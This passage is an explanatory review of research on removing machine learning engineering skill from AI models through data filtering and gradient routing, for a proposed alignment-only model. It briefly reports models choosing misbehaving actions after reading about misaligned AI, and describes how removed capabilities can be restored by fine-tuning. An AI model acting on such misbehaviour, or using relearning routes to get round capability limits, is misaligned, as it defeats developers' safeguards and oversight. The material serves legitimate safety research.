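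Besides the general factor, Epoch AI found a second, much smaller component, on which models score higher if they are good at acting on a computer and poor at vision and advanced mathematics. The highest-scoring models were all versions of Claude, so the component was named "Claudiness". Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, and this hadn't made its models exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch AI treats this as only slight evidence for the contingent world, because the component is on the edge of statistical significance.

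Model size is another reason for scores to rise together. In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor is largely a proxy for model size. When he fitted a statistical model that accounts for size separately, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. If size links the skills, their correlation is a poor guide to the effects of removing one, because leaving papers on optimisers out of the training data doesn't make the model smaller.

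Krakauer warns that comparing models from different periods also inflates the correlations, because early models are bad at everything and late ones good at everything. Epoch AI gives the same caution about benchmarks whose results span several years. When Krakauer compared only models from the same period on four benchmarks, the general factor explained 92 per cent of the variance among eight models from 2023 and early 2024, but 64 per cent among four models released since September 2024, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering. The second group is so small that the drop is only suggestive.

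*DEPART* (2026), a study of multilingual tests, gives more support for separate abilities. On tests of language understanding, a model's overall strength accounted for 66.7 per cent of the variance. On reasoning tests, the largest share of the variance, 46.3 per cent, came from particular models doing unusually well or badly on particular tests. That effect was typically about 12 points, compared with about 6 for overall strength.

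### Experiments that change the amount of code

Experiments that add or remove a skill are better evidence than correlations. In the closest existing experiments, several teams trained models from scratch with different amounts of code and tested them on tasks other than coding.

Early results suggested that training on code was important for reasoning. In *At Which Training Stage Does Code Data Help LLMs Reasoning?* (2023), a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained partly on code did better on reasoning tasks than a text-only model five times its size. But as Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) point out in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, the smaller model was also trained on more data, about 42 billion tokens (words or parts of words) against 26.5 billion, so its advantage may have had little to do with code.

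Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025) controlled the amount of data in *To Code, or Not To Code?*, training 64 models with either 470 million or 2.8 billion parameters. In the simplest comparison, six of the smaller models were each trained on 200 billion tokens, with the share of code ranging from zero to 100 per cent. Reasoning in ordinary language was best with 25 per cent code, but only 3.4 per cent better than with none (all changes in performance are relative). It declined little until code reached 75 per cent, and with only code it was 18.3 per cent worse than with none. World knowledge got worse as the share of code rose, by 3.4 per cent at 25 per cent code and 31 per cent at 75 per cent. The model trained without code scored zero on programming.

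The order of training mattered too. A model trained first on equal parts code and text, and then mainly on text, beat the text-only model by 8.2 per cent on reasoning and 4.1 per cent on world knowledge. This is the strongest evidence in the study that coding supports other abilities, but the effect is modest.

In a design like this, more code means less text, so a change in the score could come from the added code or the lost text. Petty and colleagues therefore ran two series of experiments with models of 374 million parameters. In one, they replaced text with code, and in the other, they added code to a fixed 132 billion tokens of text. In both, code helped with arithmetic and with turning sentences into logical notation, but hurt general knowledge and some purely linguistic tasks. Across a large collection of multiple-choice tasks, replacing text with code made the results more uneven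 and improved the top quarter, but did not significantly change the average.

In the largest experiment, however, removing programs from the training data improved reasoning. Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning*, built a corpus of about 10 trillion tokens and replaced its standalone programs with more of everything else. The model trained without the programs was much worse at programming but better at mathematics. The model trained with them scored 14.38 per cent lower on mathematics benchmarks on average. The difference was 47 per cent on olympiad problems and close to zero on GSM8K, a set of simpler problems. The model trained with the programs also scored a little over 2 per cent lower on two tests of common sense, PIQA and HellaSwag. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) also finds that scores on these two tests fall as the share of code rises,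 though it compares only three proportions.

Zhao and colleagues attribute their disagreement with earlier work to different definitions of code. They kept material that mixes code with explanation, such as worked problems in science or finance, and credit such material with much of the benefit that others found in code. Aryabumi and colleagues counted web-page markup as code, and their text-only corpus left out Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site with many explained programs. The two teams may therefore have removed quite different material.

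### All code, or only machine learning code

Removing all code would be a poor way to make an alignment-only model, because the model could hardly do interpretability research or build an evaluation without writing programs. General reasoning might survive, since it fell only slightly in these experiments and sometimes improved.

Removing only machine learning code should harm general reasoning much less than removing all code. If removing all code lowers reasoning performance by 3.4 per cent, removing only the machine learning code would lower it by less than 0.1 per cent, assuming that one line of code in fifty concerns machine learning and that the loss is proportional to the amount removed. Both assumptions are crude, and a small amount of good material can have a large effect. When Aryabumi and colleagues replaced a tenth of a code-only corpus with carefully made programming problems,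 reasoning improved by 9 per cent. Machine learning notebooks and papers also combine explanation, mathematics and code, much like the mixed material that Zhao and colleagues found valuable. But physics and economics provide similar mixtures, so a model could probably learn general reasoning habits from those.

The benchmarks in these studies test reasoning, knowledge and mathematics. None of them tests whether a model that has never read machine learning code can still audit a network, which is the case where the second calculation above would apply. The two experiments that varied the proportion of code most widely also used models that were small by current standards. Petty and colleagues did not study how post-training might change the results.

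Removing machine learning code might also leave much of the engineering skill in place. Zhao and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they removed mathematics instead of programs. The model that kept its mathematics did 37 per cent better on competitive programming problems from Codeforces, so part of its programming skill came from mathematics. Such links are hard to predict. *Conditional Transfer from Controlled Pretraining Mixtures to Code* (2026) varied 30 per cent of the pretraining mixture and found that the kinds of task models learned most readily were not necessarily those that helped most with code. To keep engineering skill out of a model, a developer may have to remove not only files labelled machine learning but also mathematics and numerical computing that alignment researchers need.

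## Can the skill be kept out by filtering the training data?

Developers can filter training data far more selectively than in the experiments that removed all code, leaving out just a single subject. A model that never learned the subject has no dormant skill to recover. Filters have worked well for medicine and for knowledge related to biological weapons. Machine learning engineering is harder to separate from related subjects, and models learn part of it from practice rather than from text.

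### Filtering out medicine

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to train language models that had knowledge of biology but not of medicine. They used medicine as a harmless substitute for dangerous subjects because models of the size they could train don't learn those subjects well enough to test.

Rathi and Radford began by labelling a sample of text. An existing tool splits the internal signals of Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, into thousands of features, about 600 of which had medical descriptions. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of those features, or if it activated one and was next to a token already labelled medical. The second rule labels whole phrases, such as "insert the catheter", instead of only "catheter".

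Running a model of that size over a whole training corpus would cost too much, so they trained a much smaller classifier to reproduce the labels. It gives each token a probability of being medical, and a threshold turns the probability into a decision. With a low threshold, the filter catches nearly all the medicine but also takes some biology. With a high one, it spares the biology but lets some medicine through. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 score:

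F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flagged tokens that are medical, and recall is the share of medical tokens that the classifier flags. Their best classifier scored 0.89 out of 1 on web pages.

A developer can then drop every flagged document (document filtering) or keep the documents and filter only the flagged tokens (token filtering). Token filtering takes two forms. Loss masking lets the model read the flagged tokens but doesn't train it to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a blank marker, so the model never sees them.

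Rathi and Radford trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on each version of a corpus of educational web pages. They tested the models on medical articles, biology articles and papers from unrelated fields, and also tested the largest models on exams and open-ended questions.

Filtering became more effective as the models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, token removal gave a compute slowdown of about 7,000-fold on medical text, against about 30-fold for document filtering. Both figures measure the models' error in predicting the next word of medical articles, not their success at medical tasks. The larger figure also seems to be an extrapolation. Rathi and Radford scaled data along with model size, so compute should grow roughly with the square of the size. Their smallest model, at 61 million parameters, would then have taken about (1,800 ÷ 61)² ≈ 870 times less compute than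 their largest. A 7,000-fold slowdown therefore corresponds to an unfiltered model smaller than any in the series.

The exam results don't depend on this calculation. On two sets of medical exam questions, one Indian and one American, the largest filtered models scored about as well as someone guessing. Token filtering slightly lowered their biology scores and had no noticeable effect on other subjects. When Rathi and Radford asked common health questions, the token-filtered models' answers were at most a tenth as likely to be correct as an ordinary model's, and one answer was that bone cysts are a type of bacteria.

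Token filtering did better than document filtering because documents mix subjects. One page in the labelled sample is about growing vegetables in water and mentions *E. coli* and salmonella in a single sentence. A document filter can remove that sentence only by removing the whole page. In models with 521 million parameters, token filtering consistently removed as much medical knowledge as document filtering while preserving more knowledge of biology.

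Rathi and Radford warn that the encouraging trend with scale could reverse. A large enough model might learn a subject from the few passages that slip through the filter, or from examples in a prompt. They want tests on models with more than 7 billion parameters. They also found that when they deliberately corrupted the labels, even a small increase in the error rate made filtering much less effective. A developer with a poor classifier can compensate by lowering the threshold for removing text and training a larger model, which can learn the permitted subjects from what is left. This somewhat reduces performance on everything else.

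The method is less certain to work for a practical skill. An ideal filter would remove whatever text improves medical ability. Rathi and Radford trained their classifier to find text that contains medical knowledge, and they acknowledge that the two can differ. The difference is probably larger for engineering, since Zhao and colleagues found that part of their models' programming skill came from mathematics.

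### Filtering out knowledge about weapons

O’Brien and colleagues worked with larger models, of 6.9 billion parameters, and a cruder filter based on a blocklist of about 6,000 terms characteristic of documents on biological threats. Their stronger filter dropped every document containing two or more of the terms, which removed 8.42 per cent of the documents in pretraining and 9.36 per cent in a shorter final stage on higher-quality text. A weaker version used a classifier to check the flagged documents in the final stage, which reduced the share removed there to 4.96 per cent. The classifier added less than 1 per cent to the compute used for training.

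The filtered models did no better than chance on the stricter of two tests of biological threat knowledge, and showed no apparent loss on general tests. The stricter test matters because always choosing the longest answer on the original benchmark scores 46 per cent, close to the unfiltered model's roughly 50 per cent.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within a few hundred steps. Rathi and Radford found a similar advantage for medicine. To catch up with an ordinary model, their largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much text as a model treated with a leading unlearning method.

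This kind of resistance would be less useful for machine learning engineering. The fine-tuning took about 17 hours on two chips, so computing power is hardly an obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect good training text to be the bottleneck, and note that the benchmark and datasets they relied on had cost more than $200,000 to make. But anyone who wants to restore machine learning engineering skill can download papers, code and tutorials for free.

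The developer can also restore the skill. Rathi and Radford found that retraining on the filtered-out material recovers most of the lost ability early in the process. They suggest that a company could train the filtered model first and then add the missing subject to make a fully capable version, without paying for two complete pretraining runs. This makes an alignment-only model more affordable, but it also means the company could easily abandon the restriction.

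A filtered model can still use information it is given after training. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models did well on questions about biological threats when supplied with a scientific abstract containing the answer. An alignment-only model with access to the web, or to its developer's code, would be able to look up much of the text that was filtered out. But those questions were meant to be trivial for anyone with the abstract, and reading a paper on distributed training doesn't enable someone to repair a stalled training run.

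Anthropic's experiment had a smaller effect. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on questions about such weapons fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's margin over chance. It caused no significant loss in prose, code or general knowledge. The researchers do not report what share of the data they removed, and they left for later work whether the effect survives further training.

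They compared six ways to classify documents, and a large model with written instructions did best on their test documents. But when they used it to double-check the documents that a smaller classifier had flagged, the resulting filter slightly raised the trained model's score on weapons questions. They suspect that their test documents, which a language model had written, did not resemble the real corpus. A developer can't be sure that a filter works without training a model on the filtered data.

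*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists high cost, frequent errors and slow feedback among the drawbacks of experiments with pretraining data. Some filters in use are much simpler. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developer removed duplicates, personal data and sexual content, and plans to add filters for individual harms.

### A broad subject or a narrow behaviour

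According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, so a model that never reads them can't learn it elsewhere. Being rude, or trying to comply with a harmful request, doesn't require such knowledge, and a model can pick up the tendency almost anywhere. Other teams that filtered out toxic text found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to talk into misbehaving.

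Much of machine learning engineering resembles the scientific case. It has its own papers, libraries and vocabulary, and a model is unlikely to learn how a particular optimiser works from unrelated text. Other parts are more like habits, such as changing one thing at a time when a run fails, or distrusting a result that looks too good. These habits appear in every kind of technical writing, and a good auditor needs them too. Filtering should therefore work best on specialised methods and worst on general experimental skill, which is roughly what an alignment-only model needs.

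### Choosing what to leave out

The closest thing to a filter for machine learning content comes from *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026), which studied whether reading about misbehaving AI makes a model misbehave. To do this, the researchers tried to remove discussion of AI from the training data. Their blocklist dropped any document that mentioned any of 151 general AI terms, such as "RLHF" or "transformer", nine AI laboratories or 29 AI safety organisations. It also dropped documents in which words like "robot" appeared alongside words like "kills" or "deceives". The blocklist flagged 9.30 per cent of the pretraining data, and technical terms such as "neural networks" were among the most frequent triggers.

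A filter like this would be a poor way to make an alignment-only model. It was designed to change behaviour rather than engineering skill, and it removes the alignment literature along with the engineering. It is also imprecise. It caught a podcast transcript that mostly advertised a free networking course, and the word "transformer" would presumably make it catch articles about electricity substations.

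The results do give a developer some reason to remove the alignment literature. Given a choice between a well-behaved and a misbehaving action, the filtered model chose the misbehaving one 31 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent for the unfiltered model. Chen, Tucker and colleagues likewise suggest filtering out research papers that describe how an AI could scheme or sabotage. But an alignment researcher has to read those papers. Tice and colleagues reduced the rate of misbehaviour further, to 9 per cent, by adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems to the unfiltered data. A developer could therefore keep the alignment papers and counteract their influence.

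A first attempt at a forget set for machine learning engineering might divide the material like this:

| Material | Leave out | Keep | Hard to place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research papers | New optimisers and attention mechanisms, pretraining methods | Threat models, audits, evaluations | Interpretability, alignment papers with training details |
| Code repositories | Distributed-training libraries, chip-level code for attention | Auditing and evaluation software, ordinary programs | General neural network libraries |
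| Forum answers | Why a run stalls across many chips | Python errors, statistics | Why a small fine-tuning job runs out of memory |
| Textbooks | Efficient large-scale training | Probability, linear algebra, what training rewards | Numerical optimisation, programming graphics chips |

General neural network libraries are the hardest case. Interpretability researchers use PyTorch, for example, to read a network's internal signals, but it is also widely used to build and train networks. Removing its documentation and every program that uses it would leave the model able to do hardly any interpretability work, while keeping them would teach it to write a basic training program. The practical choice is probably to keep them, accept that the model will be able to run small training jobs, and filter out material on making large ones cheaper.

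Even that narrower target overlaps with work in other fields. Weather forecasters also divide a calculation among thousands of processors and have to deal with the ones that fail. Their code would stay in the training data because few people would think of it as machine learning.

Forum answers are also hard to filter because they are short, often lack context, and may solve a large-scale problem without naming it. An answer about two processes that wait for each other forever could concern a web server or a training run. A classifier given the question as well as the answer would do better, but often the same answer applies to both settings.

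### Alignment papers with training details

*Deep Ignorance* shows why sorting whole papers is difficult. An alignment researcher ought to know its findings, which are about safeguards, but its appendices also give the architecture and training settings of its models and a calculation of how fast the chips ran. Rathi and Radford's paper has a section on how small specialised classifiers can beat a larger general one, which is machine learning engineering done for safety.

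A document filter would have to keep or drop each of these papers whole. A token filter could keep the findings and remove only the speed calculation and the training settings, much as it removed the text about salmonella from the page about vegetables. But a researcher often needs the settings to judge the findings. If one method beats another only because its inventors tuned the learning rate more carefully, a reader who can't see the learning rates won't notice.

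Loss masking may be the better compromise for such papers. The model could read the settings and learn from the discussion around them without being trained to produce settings itself. The protection would be weaker than with token removal. In Rathi and Radford's relearning test, the largest model trained with loss masking needed 3 times as much text to recover as the unlearned model did, while the largest model trained with token removal needed 13 times as much.

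### How a classifier would misread interpretability

An imaginary interpretability paper shows how a language model repeats a name: a few attention heads, small units within the attention mechanism, copy it from earlier in the text. The paper gives the equation for attention, describes how the researchers trained an auxiliary network to make the model's internal signals readable, and reports what happens when they switch off individual heads.

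A blocklist would drop the paper, because "attention", "learning rate" and "transformer" appear on every page. A token classifier would keep most of the text but could easily remove the equation and the description of the auxiliary network. The model would then read that certain heads copy names but would not learn what a head computes. It might be able to summarise interpretability papers but not do the research they describe.

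The opposite error is harder to spot. Suppose the paper mentions in passing that switching off a third of the heads barely affects the model's predictions. An interpretability researcher can use this as a clue about where the memory sits, but an engineer can use it to run the model with less compute. The sentence contains no engineering vocabulary, so a classifier that looks for engineering knowledge would probably let it through.

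Better labels would reduce both errors, but they are hard to produce. Rathi and Radford had help from models far more capable than the ones they were training, and they point out that this advantage shrinks as the trained model approaches the frontier. Few people can say which sentences in an interpretability paper would help an engineer. Rathi and Radford also found that cruder labels, applied to whole sentences or documents, produced filters almost as good as those produced with token labels. That result is somewhat encouraging, but they were separating medicine from biology, and that boundary is better established than the one between machine learning engineering and alignment research.

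A filtered model may also have trouble telling kinds of engineering apart. Rathi and Radford's filtered models could still recognise medical text, and those trained with token removal were easier than ordinary models to train to refuse health questions. But the models had difficulty distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A model filtered in the same way for engineering might learn to refuse engineering requests in general, but not to distinguish a small auditing job from work on a large training run.

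### Skill that comes from practice

Filtering a text corpus doesn't remove the programming practice a model gets in post-training. Much of this practice is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a program scores the results, and training strengthens whatever led to a good score. None of the filtering experiments described above included this stage.

*PRISM* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much each stage of training can contribute. It took models from six families through mid-training (further training on selected text after pretraining) and then reinforcement learning. Mid-training raised the average score on six benchmarks by 14 to 18 points, and reinforcement learning added another 8 to 12. If engineering skill divided the same way, about 31 to 46 per cent of the measured gain would come from practice during reinforcement learning. But without mid-training, reinforcement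 learning was much less effective, and most models' scores on a hard mathematics competition stayed near zero. Removing text could therefore also reduce what a model gains from practice.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model's performance on machine learning tasks if the model can already produce valid solutions occasionally. In *Reinforcement Learning for Machine Learning Engineering Agents*, Yang, He-Yueya and Liang (2025) trained a small open model with 3 billion parameters on 12 tasks from Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. The trained model performed 22 per cent better on average than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model that received no such training. Training took one to three days per task on eight chips. Yang and colleagues trained the model on each task separately, so it may not have gained much general skill. They also chose only tasks on which the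 model could produce a valid solution at least once in 128 attempts before training, because otherwise there would have been nothing to reward.

That condition may decide whether a filtered model could regain the skill through practice. In *Primitives and Paths*, Qu (2026) tested it with small models and artificial tasks that each combined several simpler operations. Some models could perform every operation reliably but never produced a complete solution during training, and reinforcement learning did not improve them. After a modest number of worked examples, these models sometimes succeeded, and reinforcement learning then produced large gains.

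A filtered model would keep Python, statistics and linear algebra. A program that trains a small classifier is a few dozen lines long, so a good programmer with no machine learning background might occasionally get one to work. Reinforcement learning could build on those occasional successes. Training one model across thousands of chips requires many more correct decisions before anything works, so chance successes should be much rarer. If Qu's result holds for larger models, filtering should protect best against the large-scale skills that matter most to the proposal.

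The amount of text that slips through the filter also matters. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained models with 100 million parameters on artificial word problems. They varied how much of the pretraining data used one kind of setting, which appeared only in very simple problems. When that setting made up 0.1 per cent of the data or less, later reinforcement learning did not extend the models' reasoning to it. At 1 per cent, reinforcement learning worked even for problems with 20 steps.

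A good filter could get below the lower figure. Suppose engineering text makes up 1 per cent of a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, and the filter catches 90 per cent of it. The remainder is 0.1 per cent of the corpus, or 20 billion tokens, which is twice as much text as Zhang and colleagues used to pretrain each model. The filtered corpus is probably clean enough if the proportion of engineering text determines what a model can learn later, but it isn't if the absolute amount matters. Experiments on models this small can't settle which is the case.

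The developer would also have to filter the practice tasks. Machine learning tasks are easy to leave out because they are slow to run, so a developer would only include them deliberately. According to *Synthetic Sandbox for Training Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026), running the code for one attempt at such a task takes nearly 200 seconds on average, because it often involves training a model, whereas the tests for ordinary software finish in seconds. Ordinary coding tasks are a bigger problem. A model that practises finding faults in large programs also gets better at finding faults in training code, and a model meant for auditing and evaluation design needs that practice.

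## Can the skill be confined to a part of the network that can be deleted?

A filter has to find engineering text before training begins, and the model learns from whatever the filter misses. Gradient routing leaves the text in the training data and controls which part of the network learns from it, so that the developer can delete that part after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method. Nobody appears to have tried it on machine learning engineering, but later studies have used versions of it on biology, virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a programming language.

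### The update rule

In ordinary training, the model predicts the next token, and the training software works out how a small change to each weight would alter the error. This set of numbers is the gradient. The software then moves every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Gradient routing divides the weights into a core, c, and a module, m. In its simplest form, the label on the text decides which of them changes:

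ordinary text: c ← c − η × ∂L/∂c, and m stays fixed
engineering text: m ← m − η × ∂L/∂m, and c stays fixed

Here L is the error and η is the step size. The model still uses its core to predict engineering text, but training on that text changes only the module.

A toy model shows why the knowledge gathers in the module. Suppose the model predicts one number, which is 2 for ordinary text and 5 for engineering text. The 5 is made up of a general part of 2, which engineering text shares with ordinary text, and a special part of 3. One core weight handles the general part. Two weights respond to the special part, one in the core and one in the module, and the model adds them. All weights start at zero.

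If every text updates every weight, the two special weights receive the same gradient, so each grows to 1.5. Deleting the module then lowers the prediction for engineering text only from 5 to 3.5, because half the special knowledge remains in the core. With gradient routing, the core's special weight stays at 0 and the module's grows to 3. Deleting the module then lowers the prediction to 2, which is what a model trained only on ordinary text would predict.

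Real networks divide less cleanly, partly because the core can come to depend on the module. Cloud and colleagues routed 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to a small group of neurons in each of eight layers of their largest language model, which had 0.7 billion parameters. Deleting those neurons damaged the model's predictions of ordinary web pages at least as much as its predictions of hazardous biology texts. Brief training on web pages repaired most of the general damage. After the team then retrained the model on two of the biology texts, its error on that subject was still 0.18 above the original level, compared with 0.03 for web pages. Later versions of the method reduce the dependence by training the core partly with the module switched off.

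### Missing labels

Now suppose the developer labels only half the engineering text in the toy example, and the unlabelled half trains every weight as usual. Filtering out the labelled half would not help, because the model would learn the full 3 from the rest. With routing, the module's special weight learns from all the engineering text and the core's from only half of it, so they end at 2 and 1, and deleting the module removes two thirds of the special knowledge. If the labelled half comes first, the module's special weight reaches 3 before training reaches any unlabelled engineering text, so no error is left to correct and the core's special weight learns nothing.

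Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. They suggest that the labelled text creates useful features in the module and that the model then uses those features on similar unlabelled text, which would reduce the pressure to learn the same thing elsewhere. In one experiment, they routed only the token "California" to one dimension of a model's internal signals. After training, that dimension was also closely associated with Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Sacramento.

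This would be useful for machine learning engineering, where a classifier is bound to miss a lot, but it could also remove too much. If routing "California" attracts "Oregon", then routing papers on attention mechanisms might attract some of what the model learns from interpretability papers, and deleting the module would remove that too.

### Removing biology from a model trained on Wikipedia

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) tested a stricter version, called selective gradient masking, on labels with realistic errors in *Beyond Data Filtering*. They trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, which made up 3.7 per cent of the text. They reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 neurons in each layer for biology.

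Wikipedia's automatic classifier gave each article one topic label. On articles labelled as biology, training updated only the reserved weights. On a tenth of the other articles, the reserved weights were switched off so that the rest of the network learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated the whole network as usual. An article about a disease might contain plenty of biology but be labelled as medicine, so some of the forget set was bound to end up in this last group.

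Shilov and colleagues deleted the model's reserved weights and compared it with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed only biology articles, and the strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any given level of general performance, the model with deleted weights was worse at biology than either filtered model. The loss in general performance was equivalent to wasting 5 or 6 per cent of the training compute.

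The results for neighbouring subjects matter more for an alignment-only model, because alignment research is a neighbour of the subject being removed and would have to survive the deletion. On medicine, chemistry and environmental science, the model did somewhat worse than the weakly filtered one and better than the strictly filtered one. So it kept knowledge that the strict filter had removed, while learning less biology from those articles than the weakly filtered model did. However, medicine and chemistry have large literatures of their own, whereas much of what an interpretability researcher needs to know about networks comes from machine learning papers.

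To control the labelling errors exactly, the team also trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. When they left 20 per cent of the Spanish text unlabelled, about 144 million tokens, the model without its reserved weights did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it. By this measure, less than 1 per cent of the unlabelled Spanish had leaked into the rest of the network. Leakage fell as model size increased from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easy case, though, because almost every sentence shows which language it belongs to.

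The Wikipedia model relearned biology slowly. It needed 350 steps of fine-tuning to get back to an ordinary model's level, or 92 million tokens of biology, about two thirds as much as the original corpus contained. The strictly filtered model also took 350 steps and the weakly filtered one 325, while a model treated with a standard unlearning method took 50. The Wikipedia model may have relearned slowly partly because it was slightly weaker overall. When Shilov and colleagues allowed for this, its recovery eventually looked like that of the weakly filtered model.

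### Four modules in one model

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), from AE Studio in collaboration with Anthropic, extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), adds a small group of neurons to every layer for each subject. Each subject can be switched on or off, so one training run with four subjects gives 2⁴ = 16 configurations.

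In a first test on children's stories, each module held one topic. One prompt described a boy who wakes before dawn to a strange whirring outside his house. The model had him meet a small, glowing alien when the module for alien encounters was switched on, and see tiny robots working in the fields when it was off.

The main test used 16 billion tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens each of virology papers, nuclear physics papers, cybersecurity papers and programs in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. The model had 800 million parameters. As a compromise, its core also learned from half of the specialist batches. In the experiments with stories, a core that never learned from the special topics was worse at everything, and one that always learned from them kept much more of what it was supposed to lose.

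Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio for each subject:

compute ratio = (training steps an ordinary model needs to reach the treated model's error) ÷ (steps in the ordinary model's full run)

A ratio of 1 means no loss of ability, and 0.5 means the treated model predicts the subject only as well as an ordinary model does halfway through training. The inverse of the ratio is a kind of compute slowdown, measured along one training run instead of across models of different sizes.

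Roland and colleagues averaged their results over five configurations. The ratio for removed subjects was 0.54 with GRAM and 0.53 with filtering. For retained subjects it was 0.97 with GRAM and 0.82 with filtering, and for general text it was 0.96 with GRAM and 0.99 with filtering. The team then fine-tuned the models on about half a million tokens of each removed subject. This raised the ratio for those subjects to 0.63 with GRAM and 0.58 with filtering, and from 0.46 to 0.91 in a model treated by unlearning.

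Half a million tokens is only about 1.3 per cent of the ordinary model's training data on each subject. Roland and colleagues expect that a more determined attacker would recover part of the ability even from a filtered model. Material on engineering is free, so an attacker trying to restore that skill would have far more than half a million tokens.

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping virology and removing the other three subjects. As size increased, GRAM's ratio for the removed subjects fell from 0.70 to 0.42 and stayed close to filtering's throughout. The ratio after relearning fell from 1.09 at the smallest size to 0.45 at the largest. Part of this second decline comes from the design of the test, because the attacker's half a million tokens amounted to about a fifth of the original material on each subject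 at the smallest size but only 0.2 per cent at the largest. The results for the two largest sizes also come from single runs. Roland and colleagues caution that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects than the smaller ones, and have only fallen further behind ordinary models of their own size.

Even at the largest size, the slowdown is about 2.4-fold, far below the 7,000-fold that Rathi and Radford reported for medicine. The measures differ, but the labels probably explain much of the gap. Roland and colleagues labelled whole collections of papers, so web pages about nuclear physics or computer security stayed in the general text used to train both GRAM and the filtered models.

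### The Lisp module

Results for the removed subjects vary very widely around their average. The table gives the compute ratios with only the virology module on and with all four modules on.

| Material | Module deleted | Slowdown | All modules on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lisp programs | 0.07 | 14-fold | 0.84 |
| Nuclear physics papers | 0.65 | 1.5-fold | 0.96 |
| Cybersecurity papers | 0.76 | 1.3-fold | 0.95 |

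The Lisp module is the nearest published stand-in for specialised engineering code, and deleting it worked far better than deleting the others. Roland and colleagues chose Lisp to represent a niche or proprietary codebase. An AI company's own training software fits that description well, because it sits in known repositories, where it could be labelled almost perfectly, and little of it appears anywhere else. A module could probably hold most of what a model knows about that software. Without the module, the model wouldn't know the company's tools, but it might still be an excellent engineer.

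A programming language is easier to remove than a research skill because it is easier to recognise. Roland and colleagues could identify Lisp files by their type and take them all out of the general text. Lisp also looks unlike most other languages, with its many parentheses and its own function names, so a model that has rarely seen it will predict it badly. The model can still program. It has read 2.4 billion tokens of code in other languages and presumably knows how to divide up a problem or trace a fault. The experiment didn't try to remove these general abilities, but they are much of what a developer wants to remove in the case of machine learning engineering.

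The cybersecurity result is probably a better guide. The cybersecurity collection covers networks, operating systems and cryptography, and it shares vocabulary and ways of reasoning with the general papers and code in the core. Without the module, the model still predicted the cybersecurity papers as well as an ordinary model three quarters of the way through training. A module for machine learning engineering would have the same problem, because the alignment papers and neural network libraries that have to stay in the core contain much of the same material.

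However, error in predicting text is a crude measure of skill. Most words in a cybersecurity paper are ordinary academic English, which any model can predict. In examples from the other three subjects, Roland and colleagues found that deleting a module raised the error mostly on specialised terms, such as "fission" and "latency". A model could therefore lose much of its practical ability in a subject while its average error hardly changed. A model that predicts Lisp badly might also still write a working Lisp program when given a manual.

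### One training run, two versions

A module would let an AI company make the alignment-only model cheaply. The company would train one model with machine learning engineering routed to the module, keep the complete version for whatever work the rules allow, and give its alignment teams a copy with the module's weights deleted. Only switching the module off would not be enough, because someone could switch it back on. As with filtering, the company could easily go back to the complete version.

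Rathi and Radford suggested a simpler way to get two versions, which is to filter first and add the missing subject afterwards. Roland and colleagues tried this with LoRA, a technique that freezes a finished model and trains a small set of extra weights. In their main test, this approach was slightly better than GRAM at both removing the subjects and resisting relearning. GRAM did better when several modules were on together, but an alignment-only model may need just one.

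GRAM's other advantage, its tolerance of missing labels, is more relevant. When the team hid the labels on half of the training data, the ratio for removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with either filtering or LoRA. After relearning, GRAM's ratio rose to 0.76, still below the others. Labels for machine learning engineering would certainly be incomplete. But the team hid labels at random, whereas a real classifier misses particular kinds of text, such as a remark in an interpretability paper that a third of the attention heads can be removed. If no examples of that kind are labelled, the module may not absorb them. Roland and colleagues leave errors of this sort to future work. The Wikipedia experiment is more encouraging because its errors came from a real classifier.

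Much engineering skill also comes from practice after pretraining, and gradient routing can in principle cover that stage too. Cloud and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small agent to walk to either wanted or unwanted squares on a grid. When they could see which kind of square the agent had reached, they updated only the part of the network assigned to that kind. Otherwise they updated the whole network. After training, they used only the part for wanted squares, which steered the agent to those squares. When they could identify 5 per cent of the squares, this worked about as well as other methods did with six times as many.

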